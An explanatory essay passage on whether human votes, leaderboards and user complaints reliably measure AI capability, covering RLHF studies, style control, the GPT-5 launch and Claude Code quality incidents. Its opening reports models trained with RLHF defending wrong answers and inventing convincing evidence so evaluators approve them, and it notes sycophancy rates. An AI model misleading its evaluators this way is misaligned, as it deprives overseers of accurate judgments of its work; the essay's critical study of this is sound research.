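| QuALITY, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more answers after training, although the models were barely more accurate, if at all. The evaluators didn't put in less effort, and on programming they spent slightly longer checking the trained model's answers and wrote slightly more tests. Wen and colleagues found that the trained models defended wrong answers more consistently and invented more convincing evidence.

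In December 2025, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll challenged the claim that ordinary RLHF had caused these changes. In the code, they found that the QuALITY model saw only about the first 480 tokens of each passage during training. They had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, and it judged that 86–88% lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models never saw the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the passage.

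Chandna and colleagues retrained a model in one of the three settings, QuALITY with the Arena-based reward. With roughly the original design, reward again rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then switched to a newer model, had it reason before answering, and gave both it and the reward model the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model but again cut most of the passage from its input and hid the whole passage from the reward model. Accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. So the missing text seems to explain why the model didn't learn to answer correctly, while the choice of model or the answer format may have contributed to the original decline. The researchers did not repeat the human study or retrain a programming model, but they found that about a third of the programming problems had also lost text. They suggested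 that a tight limit on program length might have encouraged dense code that was harder to read.

The original researchers replied that developers with limited computing power often truncate texts. They said they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate raters who have no time to check a long article, and maintained that the misleading behaviour was unintended. Their reply is a reasonable defence of the reward model's setup, since real raters do skip long documents. It is less convincing for the model being trained, which could hardly learn to answer questions about text it had never seen.

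The experiment is therefore poor evidence about how often normal RLHF makes models more misleading. Its measurements of how often evaluators accepted wrong answers are more reliable, because the flaws were in the model's training and the evaluators had the passage that the model lacked. Even before RLHF, they accepted more than 40% of wrong answers on QuALITY and about 30% of wrong programs.

These results give rough values of a. In the Arena-based setting, the model was right about half the time both before and after training, so a is close to the evaluators' overall accuracy, which was about 0.59 before training and 0.52 after. If two models differed by 10 points in capability and raters compared answers like these, detecting the gap would take about 31,000 votes for answers like those from before training and 800,000 for answers like those from after.

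### Code that raters can run

Running a program can reveal errors that are hard to see in its code. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a voting site where people can run the programs they compare. In one example, two models write code for a photo gallery, and both versions look plausible when read. When a voter runs them, one displays a working grid of pictures and the other is clearly worse. Voters can also click through the result and edit the code. The site waits until both programs are ready before showing either, so that voters don't favour the faster model.

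Zhuo and colleagues analysed 4,731 votes from conversations in which the code had run. They don't report how often voters chose the program that would do better on an independent set of tests, so the size of the improvement in a is unknown.

The programming evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study could run code too, but they accepted many wrong programs. In a pilot, evaluators averaged 2.4 simple tests per program, while APPS averages 34 per problem. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the APPS tests. The untrained model's program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the APPS tests. An evaluator choosing between these two wrong programs would probably have preferred the trained model's, even though it failed more of the APPS tests.

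Running code therefore helps voters most when a fault appears in normal use, such as a gallery that doesn't load, and less when the fault appears only with an unusual input they don't think to try.

### Long tasks carried out by agents

Errors are harder to find when a model works as an agent, taking many steps on a computer, because the evidence may appear briefly partway through the task. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), annotators practised on ten examples with known answers, then judged records of an agent's attempts at 106 web tasks. At least two annotators judged each attempt. They then saw an AI verifier's verdict and reasoning and could change their judgments.

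After seeing the verifier's reasoning, the annotators reversed 16.6% of their verdicts on whether the agent had succeeded. Nearly all the reversals were from success to failure, after the verifier had found a problem they had missed. Before seeing the reasoning, they agreed with each other only moderately. Rosset and colleagues also reviewed 30 attempts from another dataset that human annotators had labelled successful, and judged 8 of them failures by their own guidelines.

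Some of these reversals may have been mistakes. Jain and colleagues found that raters who saw an AI's reasoning and verdict often followed the verdict when it was wrong, and the annotators of the web tasks saw both. People can also disagree about what counts as success. Rosset and colleagues give the example of an agent that books the right restaurant through a website other than the one the user named. The 16.6% is therefore only a rough estimate of how often people overlook failures.

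*AgentHorizon* (2026) describes a way to create long tasks with known answers. The researchers recorded people carrying out closely related instructions on a computer, then paired some recordings with the wrong instruction. In a mismatched pair, the person might complete a task competently but break one condition of the paired instruction. The benchmark has 1,373 pairs, and the researchers have so far used it to test AI judges. Showing the same pairs to people would reveal how often they notice the broken condition.

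Votes on long tasks are also slow to collect. *DSArena* (2026) gathered 2,038 votes on AI agents that analyse data and write reports, an average of about 31 for each of 66 pairs of models. On their own, 31 votes can detect only a preference of 79% to 21% or stronger. A Bradley-Terry rating is more precise because it combines votes from all the pairs, but it can't reflect errors that voters didn't notice.

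## When people prefer the less capable model

The formula for the preference margin, g(a − ½), leaves out style. Suppose that on prompts where the two models are equally correct, the new model wins a share ½ + s of the votes instead of half. Then:

preference margin = g(a − ½) + (1 − g)s

The number s is positive if raters prefer the new model's style and negative if they prefer the old model's. In the earlier example, the new model alone is right on 10% of prompts (g = 0.10) and raters choose the correct answer 80% of the time (a = 0.8), so correctness adds 3 points to the margin. If s is −0.04, style subtracts 3.6 points. The new model then gets 49.4% of the votes, even though it answers 10 more prompts per hundred correctly.

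The value of s that exactly cancels the ten-point gain depends on how often raters choose the correct answer:

| Raters choose the correct answer (a) | s that makes the vote even | The same s as an Elo gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | −0.056 | 39 |
| 80% | −0.033 | 23 |
| 60% | −0.011 | 8 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |

When raters recognise few errors, even a slight dislike of the new model's style reverses the vote. Raters can also care more about style than about truth. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and AI models judge deliberately flawed answers. The judges rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

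### The launch of GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and removed older models, including GPT-4o, from ChatGPT's menu. By most measures of capability, the new model was better. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) reported that, with web search on, its answers were about 45% less likely than GPT-4o's to contain a factual error. The research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index, ranked GPT-5 first of the 136 models it was then tracking. Many users still wanted the old model back. Three days after the launch, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said GPT-4o would return.

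The name GPT-5 covered several models. GPT-5 Chat answered immediately, while another version reasoned first, and developers could set how long it did so. In Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5 Benchmarks and Analysis* (2025), the reasoning version scored 68 on an index of eight tests at high effort, 67 at medium, 64 at low and only 44 at minimal, close to the older GPT-4.1's score. Willison (2025) quotes the researcher Ethan Mollick's complaint that asking "GPT-5" a question in ChatGPT might get you one of the best models available or one of the worst. A comparison with GPT-5 therefore means little unless it specifies the version.

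### More reasoning, lower rank

The most striking results come from SEAL Showdown, a leaderboard run by the data-labelling startup Scale AI (Bloomberg, *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena*, 2025). Its voters are unpaid but get free access to leading models. They chat with a model of their choice, and the app occasionally shows them two anonymous replies to their latest message, one from that model and one from a rival (Scale AI, *SEAL Showdown Technical Report*, 2025). Voters may recognise the style of the model they have been talking to, so the blinding is weaker than on Arena.

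In Scale AI's November 2025 *SEAL Showdown* post about GPT-5, the reasoning version ranked lower as its reasoning effort increased. The table compares its ranks among 22 models with its benchmark scores.

| GPT-5's reasoning effort | Artificial Analysis score | Showdown rank with style control | Showdown rank without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 64 | 14th | 18th |
| Medium | 67 | 19th | 18th |
| High | 68 | 21st | 20th |

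A model's rank on Showdown is one plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above its own. The full list of ranks implies that high effort did clearly worse than both low and medium effort, with or without style control, and that low effort clearly beat medium only with style control.

Voters may not be choosing worse answers. The benchmark scores for low and high effort differ by only four points, on hard tests of mathematics, science and programming. Most Showdown prompts need no more than an undergraduate education, and only 12.4% involve coding and 4.0% reasoning. On prompts like these, extra reasoning may rarely turn a wrong answer into a right one, in which case g would be close to zero and style would decide most votes. Scale AI similarly found that versions of Anthropic's Claude models that reason at length beat their ordinary counterparts on difficult prompts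 but had little advantage on the rest.

OpenAI had tuned the reasoning version for programming and for work as an agent, so Scale AI also ranked the models on coding prompts alone. At low effort, the model ranked slightly higher on these than on other prompts (8th versus 10th), and at high effort it ranked slightly lower (18th versus 17th). Scale cautions that coding questions in a chat app may not resemble the work the model was meant for.

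Scale also asked annotators to write prompts specifically to reveal differences in capability between GPT-5 and twelve other models. Leaving out ties, GPT-5's share of the votes ranged from 25% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to 53% against OpenAI's o4-mini. Its overall share was roughly 35%, based on the rows of Scale's table. Those rows add up to 918 comparisons, but Scale reports a total of 846 and doesn't explain the difference in its post. Nine of the twelve results are too far below 50% to be plausible as chance, and the other three are compatible with an even split.

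In one of the nine, GPT-5 beat the June 2025 release of Gemini 2.5 Pro in only 28% of votes. Epoch AI gives GPT-5 an index score of 150 and this Gemini release 145. GPT-5 solved 91% of a set of competition-style maths problems and Gemini solved 84%, but they were almost equal on graduate-level science questions, at 86% and 85%.

Scale concludes that benchmark performance doesn't translate directly into users' preferences. Its data support that conclusion but don't show why GPT-5 lost. The annotators may have missed errors in other models' answers, or disliked GPT-5's style when both answers were right. GPT-5 may also have been worse at what they asked it to do, since a model can lead on benchmarks and still misread an ordinary request. Scale didn't report how many of the answers were correct.

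Showdown and Arena rank two versions of GPT-5 in opposite orders. On Showdown, GPT-5 Chat tied for first with style control, far above the reasoning version at any effort level. In Arena's (2026) November 22 ranking of 427 models, the reasoning version at high effort is 113th and GPT-5 Chat is 126th. Both sites use anonymous votes, so the order seems to depend on who votes, what they ask and how the site displays the answers. On Showdown, Scale AI used each model's raw output and noticed that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which often left out formatting, tended to rank lower.

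People can also prefer answers produced with more reasoning. In an OpenAI comparison on more than 1,000 realistic reasoning prompts, outside experts preferred GPT-5 pro, which thinks for longer, to the ordinary reasoning version 67.8% of the time. GPT-5 pro also made 22% fewer major errors. The prompts were chosen from work that requires reasoning, and the raters were experts, so both g and a were probably higher than on Showdown.

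### Is GPT-4o's lead in Surge's study real?

Surge AI compared GPT-4o, the model people missed, with its replacement, GPT-5 Chat. In 850 conversations, 490 paid evaluators talked to both models side by side, labelled A and B in random order. They wrote their own prompts on topics such as venting, sensitive life advice and casual chat. Surge deliberately left out science and advanced reasoning. Evaluators preferred GPT-4o in 48% of conversations and GPT-5 in 43%, and 9% were ties.

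Surge says early in its report that evaluators "slightly preferred" GPT-4o, but calls this "a clear preference" in its conclusion. The percentages correspond to about 408 votes against 366. If evaluators had no preference, the difference would have a standard error of √774, or about 28 votes. The observed difference of 42 votes is 1.5 standard errors, and a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 13% of the time. Even if rounding reduced GPT-4o's reported lead as much as possible, that probability would be about 7%, so the result isn't significant at the 5% level.

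Excluding ties, GPT-4o's share is 52.7%, with a 95% interval from about 49% to 56%. This range is compatible with both no preference and a lead of more than 40 Elo points. If the true share were 52.7%, an experimenter would need about 3,500 decisive votes for a 90% chance of detecting the preference. These figures assume the votes are independent, but 490 people gave the 850 verdicts, so the real uncertainty is probably a little larger.

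A larger study of the same kind still wouldn't test whether GPT-4o was more capable, because replies to someone who is venting can't be marked correct or incorrect. The result is closer to an estimate of s. Taken at face value, it puts GPT-5's s on these topics at −0.027, which would cancel most of the ten-point gain in the earlier example and leave the more correct model with 50.5% of the votes. But people who dislike GPT-5's manner when they are upset may not mind it when they want help with a spreadsheet.

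The evaluators also noticed differences that the close vote doesn't show. They found some sycophancy, meaning excessive flattery or agreement, in 9% of GPT-4o's conversations and 2% of GPT-5's. They criticised both models for sounding robotic more than half the time, though GPT-4o did better. GPT-5 was better at asking follow-up questions. One evaluator felt that GPT-4o understood the vulnerability in a prompt and answered like a friend. Another, who wanted practical advice, disliked being told "you're worthy of love, just as you are".

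Scale and Surge both sell human feedback to AI developers, so they benefit from evidence that benchmarks don't measure what people want. Surge says it paid for the study itself and didn't work with any lab. The commercial interest is a good reason to check the companies' arithmetic and wording, but it doesn't make the votes wrong.

VentureBeat reported that an anonymous developer had built a public website for blind tests of GPT-4o against GPT-5 Chat, and that a slight majority of the people who posted their results online had preferred GPT-5. This is only anecdotal evidence for GPT-5, because people chose whether to post and nobody published the full totals. The developer also told both models to write short answers without formatting, so that voters couldn't easily tell which was which. Those instructions are sensible in a blind test, but they remove some of the style that users missed.

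### How style control works

Leaderboards try to remove the effect of style statistically. The group that created Chatbot Arena introduced the usual method in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). It adds measurable features of the two answers to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …)))

Here a and b are the models' scores, as in the original formula. Each z measures how the two answers differ in one feature, and each γ measures how much that difference affects votes. For length, z starts from this ratio:

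(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Answers of 40 and 20 tokens give 0.33, while answers of 520 and 500 tokens give only 0.02, although both pairs differ by 20 tokens. The analyst then rescales the ratios to make the features comparable, and finds the scores and γ values that best fit the votes. The published ranking uses only the scores, and estimates how people would vote if the two answers had the same length and formatting.

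LMSYS controlled for length, headers, bold text and lists. Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists and less for the others. If each feature was scaled to a standard deviation of 1, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival gains about 43 Elo points, enough to turn an even vote into 56 to 44.

Correcting for length and formatting changed the ranking considerably. GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Most of Claude's rise came from the formatting correction, since controlling for length alone moved it only to 14th.

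There is some evidence that style control removes the effect of style on ratings. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), researchers told a Llama model to answer in more detail, and an AI judge's ratings of it rose substantially. With style control, the ratings no longer favoured the detailed version. This is a cleaner test than comparing different models because both versions came from the same model, but human voters might respond differently from an AI judge.

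### What style control misses and what it takes away

The correction covers only the features that someone thought to measure. The original version ignored tone, although very positive answers had been beating neutral ones 64% of the time. When Arena's *Sentiment Control* added emoji and emotional tone, the ranking changed again, with Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick falling and Claude 3.7 rising. Humour, confidence and tact could also affect the ranking.

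Each feature also gets one coefficient for everybody, although people disagree about style and their tastes depend on the task. *RSI Arena* (2026), which asks people to compare models trained by other AI models, reports a length coefficient of 0.17 in its first stage and 0.39 in its second. In the second stage, a model from NVIDIA led one trained by Astra by 93 Elo points without style control. With style control, the Astra-trained model led by 7 points, which was too close to call. In a short follow-up round, voters chose NVIDIA's model over the Astra-trained one by 39 to 18. The style-controlled scores estimate how people would vote if the answers had the same style, but people voted on answers that differed in style.

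Style control can also remove credit for real quality. LMSYS gives the example of a model that works through a problem step by step, which makes the answer longer and may also make it better. The regression can't separate voters' preference for extra words from their preference for extra substance. Suppose half of the 43-point advantage of longer answers comes from useful content. A model whose answers are one standard deviation longer than its rivals' then loses 43 points but should lose only about 21.

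Scale AI's correction for loading time has this problem. Scale found that people tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. It suggests that people may associate waiting with careful thought, but acknowledges that an unmeasured factor could explain the preference. Because slow answers win more votes, the correction lowers the scores of slow models. This may be why GPT-5 at low effort beats GPT-5 at medium effort only with style control. If slower answers won because the extra reasoning improved them, the correction wrongly lowered slow models' scores.

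Sometimes the style is what the user asked for. Arena found that very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users write prompts such as "Roast me", where a polite, balanced reply fails the task.

A more reliable way to separate style from substance is to change only an answer's style and see whether the votes change, as in the experiment where lawyers judged legal documents of different lengths. LMSYS said it hoped to run randomised trials of this kind. Even a perfect correction for style would remove only the (1 − g)s part of the margin, so two models can have the same style-controlled rating even if one makes many more mistakes that nobody notices.

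### When being liked is part of the task

In conversation, style is often part of the task, so treating it as a source of error can be a mistake. Some of Surge AI's evaluators wanted to vent, and the models gave them bulleted lists of solutions. The advice may have been sound, but it wasn't what they wanted. There is no answer key for comforting a friend, and the person seeking comfort is probably the best judge of whether it worked. One user quoted by Platformer said that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. For someone who uses a chatbot this way, a preference for GPT-4o is direct evidence about quality, and a statistical correction for warmth would remove what the comparison should measure.

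This is a good argument for using votes to choose a conversational partner, but it doesn't show that the preferred model is more capable in general. Somebody who finds GPT-4o more comforting has learned little about which model is more likely to get a drug dose or a tax rule right.

Even in conversation, what people like immediately may not be what helps them. In one of Surge's examples, a person frustrated by their lack of success in dating asked for advice. GPT-4o mostly offered reassurance, while GPT-5 suggested asking trusted friends for feedback. This evaluator preferred GPT-5, but someone else might have chosen the reassurance and kept having the same problem. OpenAI reports that GPT-5 gave sycophantic replies to fewer than 6% of prompts designed to provoke them, down from 14.5%, and acknowledges that reducing sycophancy can make users less satisfied. Researchers could ask people a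 few weeks later what they did with the advice and whether their situation had improved, which would measure more than whether they liked the answer.

A developer can also change a model's tone without retraining it from scratch. OpenAI launched GPT-5 with four optional personalities, including a supportive "Listener", and later promised to make the default personality warmer. If GPT-5 lost votes because it seemed cold, changes like these might win them back, but changing GPT-4o's tone would not correct its factual errors.

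## Users' impressions that a model has changed

People who say a chatbot has got worse are usually comparing its current answers with their memory of earlier ones. They know which answers are new, and their requests have often changed. A programmer may have wanted a short script in March and a change to a large program in April, which is harder for any model. A blind comparison avoids these problems because people see two models' answers to the same prompt without knowing which model wrote which.

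Users' expectations change too. When users complained about GPT-4 in 2023, Willison (2023), in *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren't convinced*, thought it more likely that they were noticing more flaws as the novelty wore off. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* mentions a similar explanation for complaints about Claude in 2026.

Complaints also spread, because someone who reads that a model has got worse may start blaming it for errors they would have ignored before. A thousand complaints that follow one popular post are therefore much weaker evidence than a thousand independent judgments, as are repeated votes from the same few raters.

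### Hits and false alarms

Psychologists study judgments like these with signal detection theory, which distinguishes four outcomes:

| | The model changed | The model did not change |
|---|---|---|
| Users report a change | Hit | False alarm |
| Users report nothing | Miss | Correct rejection |

Users' reports that a model has changed are more reliable if users seldom complain when nothing has changed. Anyone who argues that a change was real because users noticed it is assuming that every such report is correct.

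Luck alone can produce many complaints. Suppose a programmer gives a model 50 tasks a week, the model completes 80% of them on average, and the programmer complains whenever it completes at least five fewer than the week before. If the model never changes, the programmer still complains in about 13% of weeks. If the model's success rate falls to 75%, the chance of a complaint in the first week after the drop is about 32%. One person's complaint is weak evidence of a decline because it is only 2.4 times as likely after a real decline as in a week with no change.

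A more patient programmer might complain only when the model completes at least ten fewer tasks. That happens in about 0.9% of ordinary weeks and 4.7% of weeks when the success rate falls to 75%. To compare the two programmers' sensitivity, a psychologist would calculate:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z is the inverse of Φ, so z(0.5) is 0. The result is about 0.65 for the quick complainer and 0.70 for the patient one. The two are almost equally good at telling a real decline from bad luck, but the quick one complains 15 times as often when nothing has changed.

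Among 100,000 users who are quick to complain, about 13,000 would complain in an ordinary week and 32,000 after the model declined. Anyone who knew the usual number would see the difference immediately, but others might take even the ordinary 13,000 complaints as proof that the model had got worse.

*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) provides a rough baseline for how often users report a decline. It covers 137,154 posts on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT from December 2022 to November 2025. About 3.0% mentioned a recent decline in quality, or nearly four posts a day. Some of those declines were probably real, so 3.0% is not a false-alarm rate. The share was 6.6% among posts about companionship with ChatGPT and 1.0% among posts about using it for therapy, so a change in who is posting can alter the rate even if the model stays the same.

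Raw counts are harder to interpret than shares. In the week after GPT-5's launch, the forum had about 700 posts a day, compared with an average of 125. If the share of posts mentioning a decline had stayed at 3.0%, the number of such posts would still have risen from about 4 a day to about 21 because people were posting more.

Long-term trends in user dissatisfaction are a poor guide to capability. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) found that the share of Reddit posts about OpenAI's models that were negative rose from 27% in late 2022 to 46% in late 2025. OpenAI's best models became far more capable over those three years.

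The likelihood that a surge in complaints reflects a real fault also depends on how common faults are. Suppose complaints surge in 80% of weeks with a real fault and in 20% of weeks without one. If one week in 20 has a fault, only 17% of surges coincide with one, compared with half if one week in five has a fault.

### Three bugs in August and September 2025

Users who complained about Claude in the summer of 2025 had good reason to. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) reports that on August 5 the company began misrouting some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. At first this affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. The problem grew after a routine change on August 29 to how Anthropic distributed requests among servers, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of requests.

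Two more bugs appeared around August 25. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or syntax errors into code. The other sometimes stopped a model from considering the most probable next token.

Anthropic found the first reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and began investigating in late August, when the reports became more frequent and persistent. On September 9, Anthropic announced in *Model output quality* (2025) that it had found and fixed two bugs, and thanked users for detailed reports that had helped isolate them. This public confirmation came five weeks after the first bug appeared and 11 days after that bug got much worse.

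Anthropic's evaluations had missed the decline partly "because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes", according to a passage that Willison quotes. The company said it would start running quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers. Even continuous evaluation might not have caught the first bug early. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server and every one of them fails, the average score falls by at most 0.8 points, which is less than the standard error of about 2 points for a 500-task evaluation of a model that gets 70% of tasks right.

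The bug affected some users more than others. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong server, and their follow-up messages were then likely to go to the same server. One programmer could therefore have repeated problems while a colleague noticed none, and both could describe their experience accurately.

In these complaints, users as a group correctly detected a decline, but some individual complaints may have been wrong. Even in the worst hour, 84% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the right servers, and some people unaffected by any of the bugs may have mistaken ordinary errors for a decline. Users also couldn't tell what had caused the problem. Anthropic attributed it entirely to the bugs and denied ever reducing quality because of demand or server load.

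### Three product changes in March and April 2026

Complaints about Claude Code grew again in the spring of 2026. On April 23, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced them to three changes in the product. The underlying models had not changed, and developers who used them directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected.

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | What Anthropic's tests showed |
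|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 | April 7 | Slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits |
| Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | March 26 | April 10 | Nothing wrong before release |
| Instruction to keep answers short | April 16 | April 20 | No decline before release, then a 3% drop on one evaluation |

Anthropic started looking into complaints in early March, but again found them hard to tell from normal variation. At first, its staff couldn't reproduce the problems, either by using the product or by running evaluations. The full explanation came seven weeks after the first change and four weeks after the reasoning bug appeared.

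The bug came from an attempt to save time and money. Claude Code was supposed to delete old reasoning once if a user returned after more than an hour. Instead, it kept deleting reasoning at every later turn, so the model worked without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. As one would expect from such a fault, users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. The bug got through human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, and two unrelated experiments inside Anthropic made it harder to reproduce. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

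The length instruction limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and, unless a task needed more, 100 words in its final answer. Weeks of testing had shown no decline. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from its instructions to the model and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed the 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

The complaints about reasoning effort are different because Anthropic had told users, in a message inside Claude Code, that the model would think less by default. The message may have led them to expect worse answers and so to find them. Anthropic's tests showed a small decline, so these users were right, but they might not have noticed it without the message. Most users kept the medium setting even after Anthropic made it easier to see and change.

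Some complaints had more than one possible cause. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic announced on March 26, the day the reasoning bug appeared, that subscribers would use up their session limits faster at busy times. Anthropic believes the bug also made people reach their limits sooner. A subscriber who ran out of usage sooner than usual that week had noticed a real difference but could not have known which change caused it.

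The most detailed complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in AMD's AI group. On April 2 she published an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She argued that since February the model had been reasoning less, giving up early more often, and editing code before researching the problem.

Logs are better evidence than memory because they record what the model did, but they lack a control group, and the work itself may have changed between February and April. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* says that the symptoms Laurenzo reported align closely with Anthropic's three causes. The dates fit less well, because the decline she described began before any of the three changes, and she published two weeks before the length instruction and one week into the reasoning bug. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, pointed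 to another change, a switch to "adaptive thinking" on February 9. He also said that an update on February 12 had hidden the model's reasoning without affecting it. Updates like that can distort users' measurements of how much a model thinks.

Users' estimates of the size of the decline are also doubtful. One popular post claimed that Claude had become 67% "dumber". According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, the head of a security company said his team had measured a 47% drop in code quality. Anthropic confirmed that there were problems, but not these larger figures. Its own 3% figure is not directly comparable, since it measures only the effect of the length instruction on one evaluation.

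Complaints continued after Anthropic said it had fixed everything. One user told the company that Claude Code had been "barely usable" for the past couple of days. This user may have stopped trusting the product and raised a false alarm, or may have noticed a real problem that Anthropic hadn't found. A Reddit user reported that the length instruction was still in place after its announced removal.

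### BridgeBench's 15-point fall

A benchmark can also wrongly suggest that a model has got worse. On April 12, 2026, BridgeMind, which runs an AI hallucination test called BridgeBench, announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3% accuracy and second place to 68.3% and tenth place. BridgeMind said this proved that Anthropic had weakened the model.

Paul Calcraft, an outside software and AI researcher, objected that the first run had used 6 tasks and the second 30. Calcraft said that the score on the six shared tasks had fallen only from 87.6% to 85.4%, mostly because of a single invented answer, and that nobody had repeated the test. VentureBeat doesn't explain why the first run scored 87.6% in this comparison and 83.3% in BridgeMind's post.

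With so few tasks, even the original 15-point fall could easily be due to chance. If each task were scored as pass or fail, the difference between the two runs would have a standard error of about 17 points. Partial credit would reduce the standard error, but the other 24 tasks may also have been harder.

The timing also weakens BridgeMind's claim. By April 12, Anthropic had restored the higher reasoning effort and fixed the reasoning bug, and it had not yet added the length instruction. Unless BridgeMind ran the second test several days before announcing the result, none of the three known problems was present during the test. The claim looks like a false alarm, although many people who complained about Claude Code that spring were right.

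### GPT-4 in 2023

An earlier dispute over GPT-4 shows how a real change can be mistaken for a general loss of ability. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and the cheaper GPT-3.5. They told each version to think step by step and asked it whether 1,000 numbers were prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

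GPT-4's average answer also shrank from 638 characters to 4, so anybody could have told the two versions apart on this task. Despite the instruction to reason, the June version gave only an answer, nearly always that the number was not prime. Half the numbers were prime, so it scored about 50%.

The first version of the study had used only prime numbers, so Normal Tech's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* tested 500 numbers that were not prime. It concluded that both versions of GPT-4 were mostly guessing. The March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version "not prime", so the first test had made the March version look accurate and the June version look inaccurate.

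The revised test, with 500 numbers of each kind, partly addresses this criticism, because a model that always answered "prime" would score 50%, not 84%. But the two tests used different non-primes. Normal Tech chose products of two primes and excluded any number with a factor below 30. The revised test drew at random from all the non-primes between 1,000 and 20,000, about 95% of which have a factor below 30. The March version probably recognised easy cases, such as even numbers, and guessed on the hard ones.

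Normal Tech objected more broadly that the study had measured behaviour, not capability. On programming problems, for example, the June version had started adding text around its code. The study counted these answers as failures because they would not run as written, though a user could fix this by deleting the extra text. It did not check whether the code itself was correct.

The distinction matters less to someone whose software sends the same request every day. If the share of usable answers falls, the service has become worse at that job, even if a different prompt would bring the share back up. But the fall on one set of prompts doesn't show that GPT-4 had become worse in general. In the same study, its June version did better than the March version on questions that required combining several facts.

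### Misjudging one's own work

People can misjudge an AI tool's effect even on work they have just done themselves. In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran a trial in which 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 real tasks and could use AI on some of them, chosen at random. Dubach reports that the programmers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster.

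The slowdown finding is out of date. METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for programmers who had also been in the first trial, and 4% less for new recruits, though both confidence intervals included zero. METR thinks the real gains were probably larger, because many programmers refused to take part or held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

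METR still regards people's own estimates of their speed as unreliable. The trial compared working with AI to working without it, which is usually a much bigger difference than a change of model version. If people can get the direction of that effect wrong, a feeling that last week's update slowed them down is poor evidence by itself. However, the trial measured time, and programmers may be better at noticing that a program is broken than at judging how long they took to write it.

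### Daily measurements

Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* describes an independent group that began testing Claude Code daily on a fixed set of programming tasks because of Anthropic's 2025 bugs. The group always uses the latest release of Claude Code, so its tests can detect faults in the product as well as in the model.

Small declines are hard to detect with daily tests. If a tracker runs 50 tasks a day and the model completes 54% of them, each day's score has a standard error of 7 percentage points. To have a 90% chance of detecting a fall from 54% to 51%, the tracker would need to run about 4,700 separate tasks before the change and the same number after it.

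Repeating the same tasks makes the comparison more precise. *When LLMs get significantly worse* gives a formula for this, in which f is the share of tasks whose result changes between versions and δ is the fall in accuracy:

n = f × (1.645 + 1.282)² / δ²

If 10% of results change, as is typical of the compressed models in that paper, about 950 tasks are enough to detect a 3-point fall. An agent's results probably vary more from run to run, and if 30% change, detecting the same fall takes about 2,900 tasks. The paper also recommends dropping tasks whose results are unlikely to change. Doing so cut one benchmark almost in half while keeping most of the informative questions.

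Brown reports in *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days* that Claude Code's success rate rose from about 54% with Opus 4.6 to about 65% with Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 came out on April 16, 2026, when many users were complaining that Claude Code had got worse. Brown's tracker later showed a drop to about 52%, which Brown calls statistically significant at the 5% level. But a 5% test applied every day for 95 days should produce about five false alarms even if nothing changes. Brown also sells a service for switching between models, and so benefits if customers worry that one has declined.

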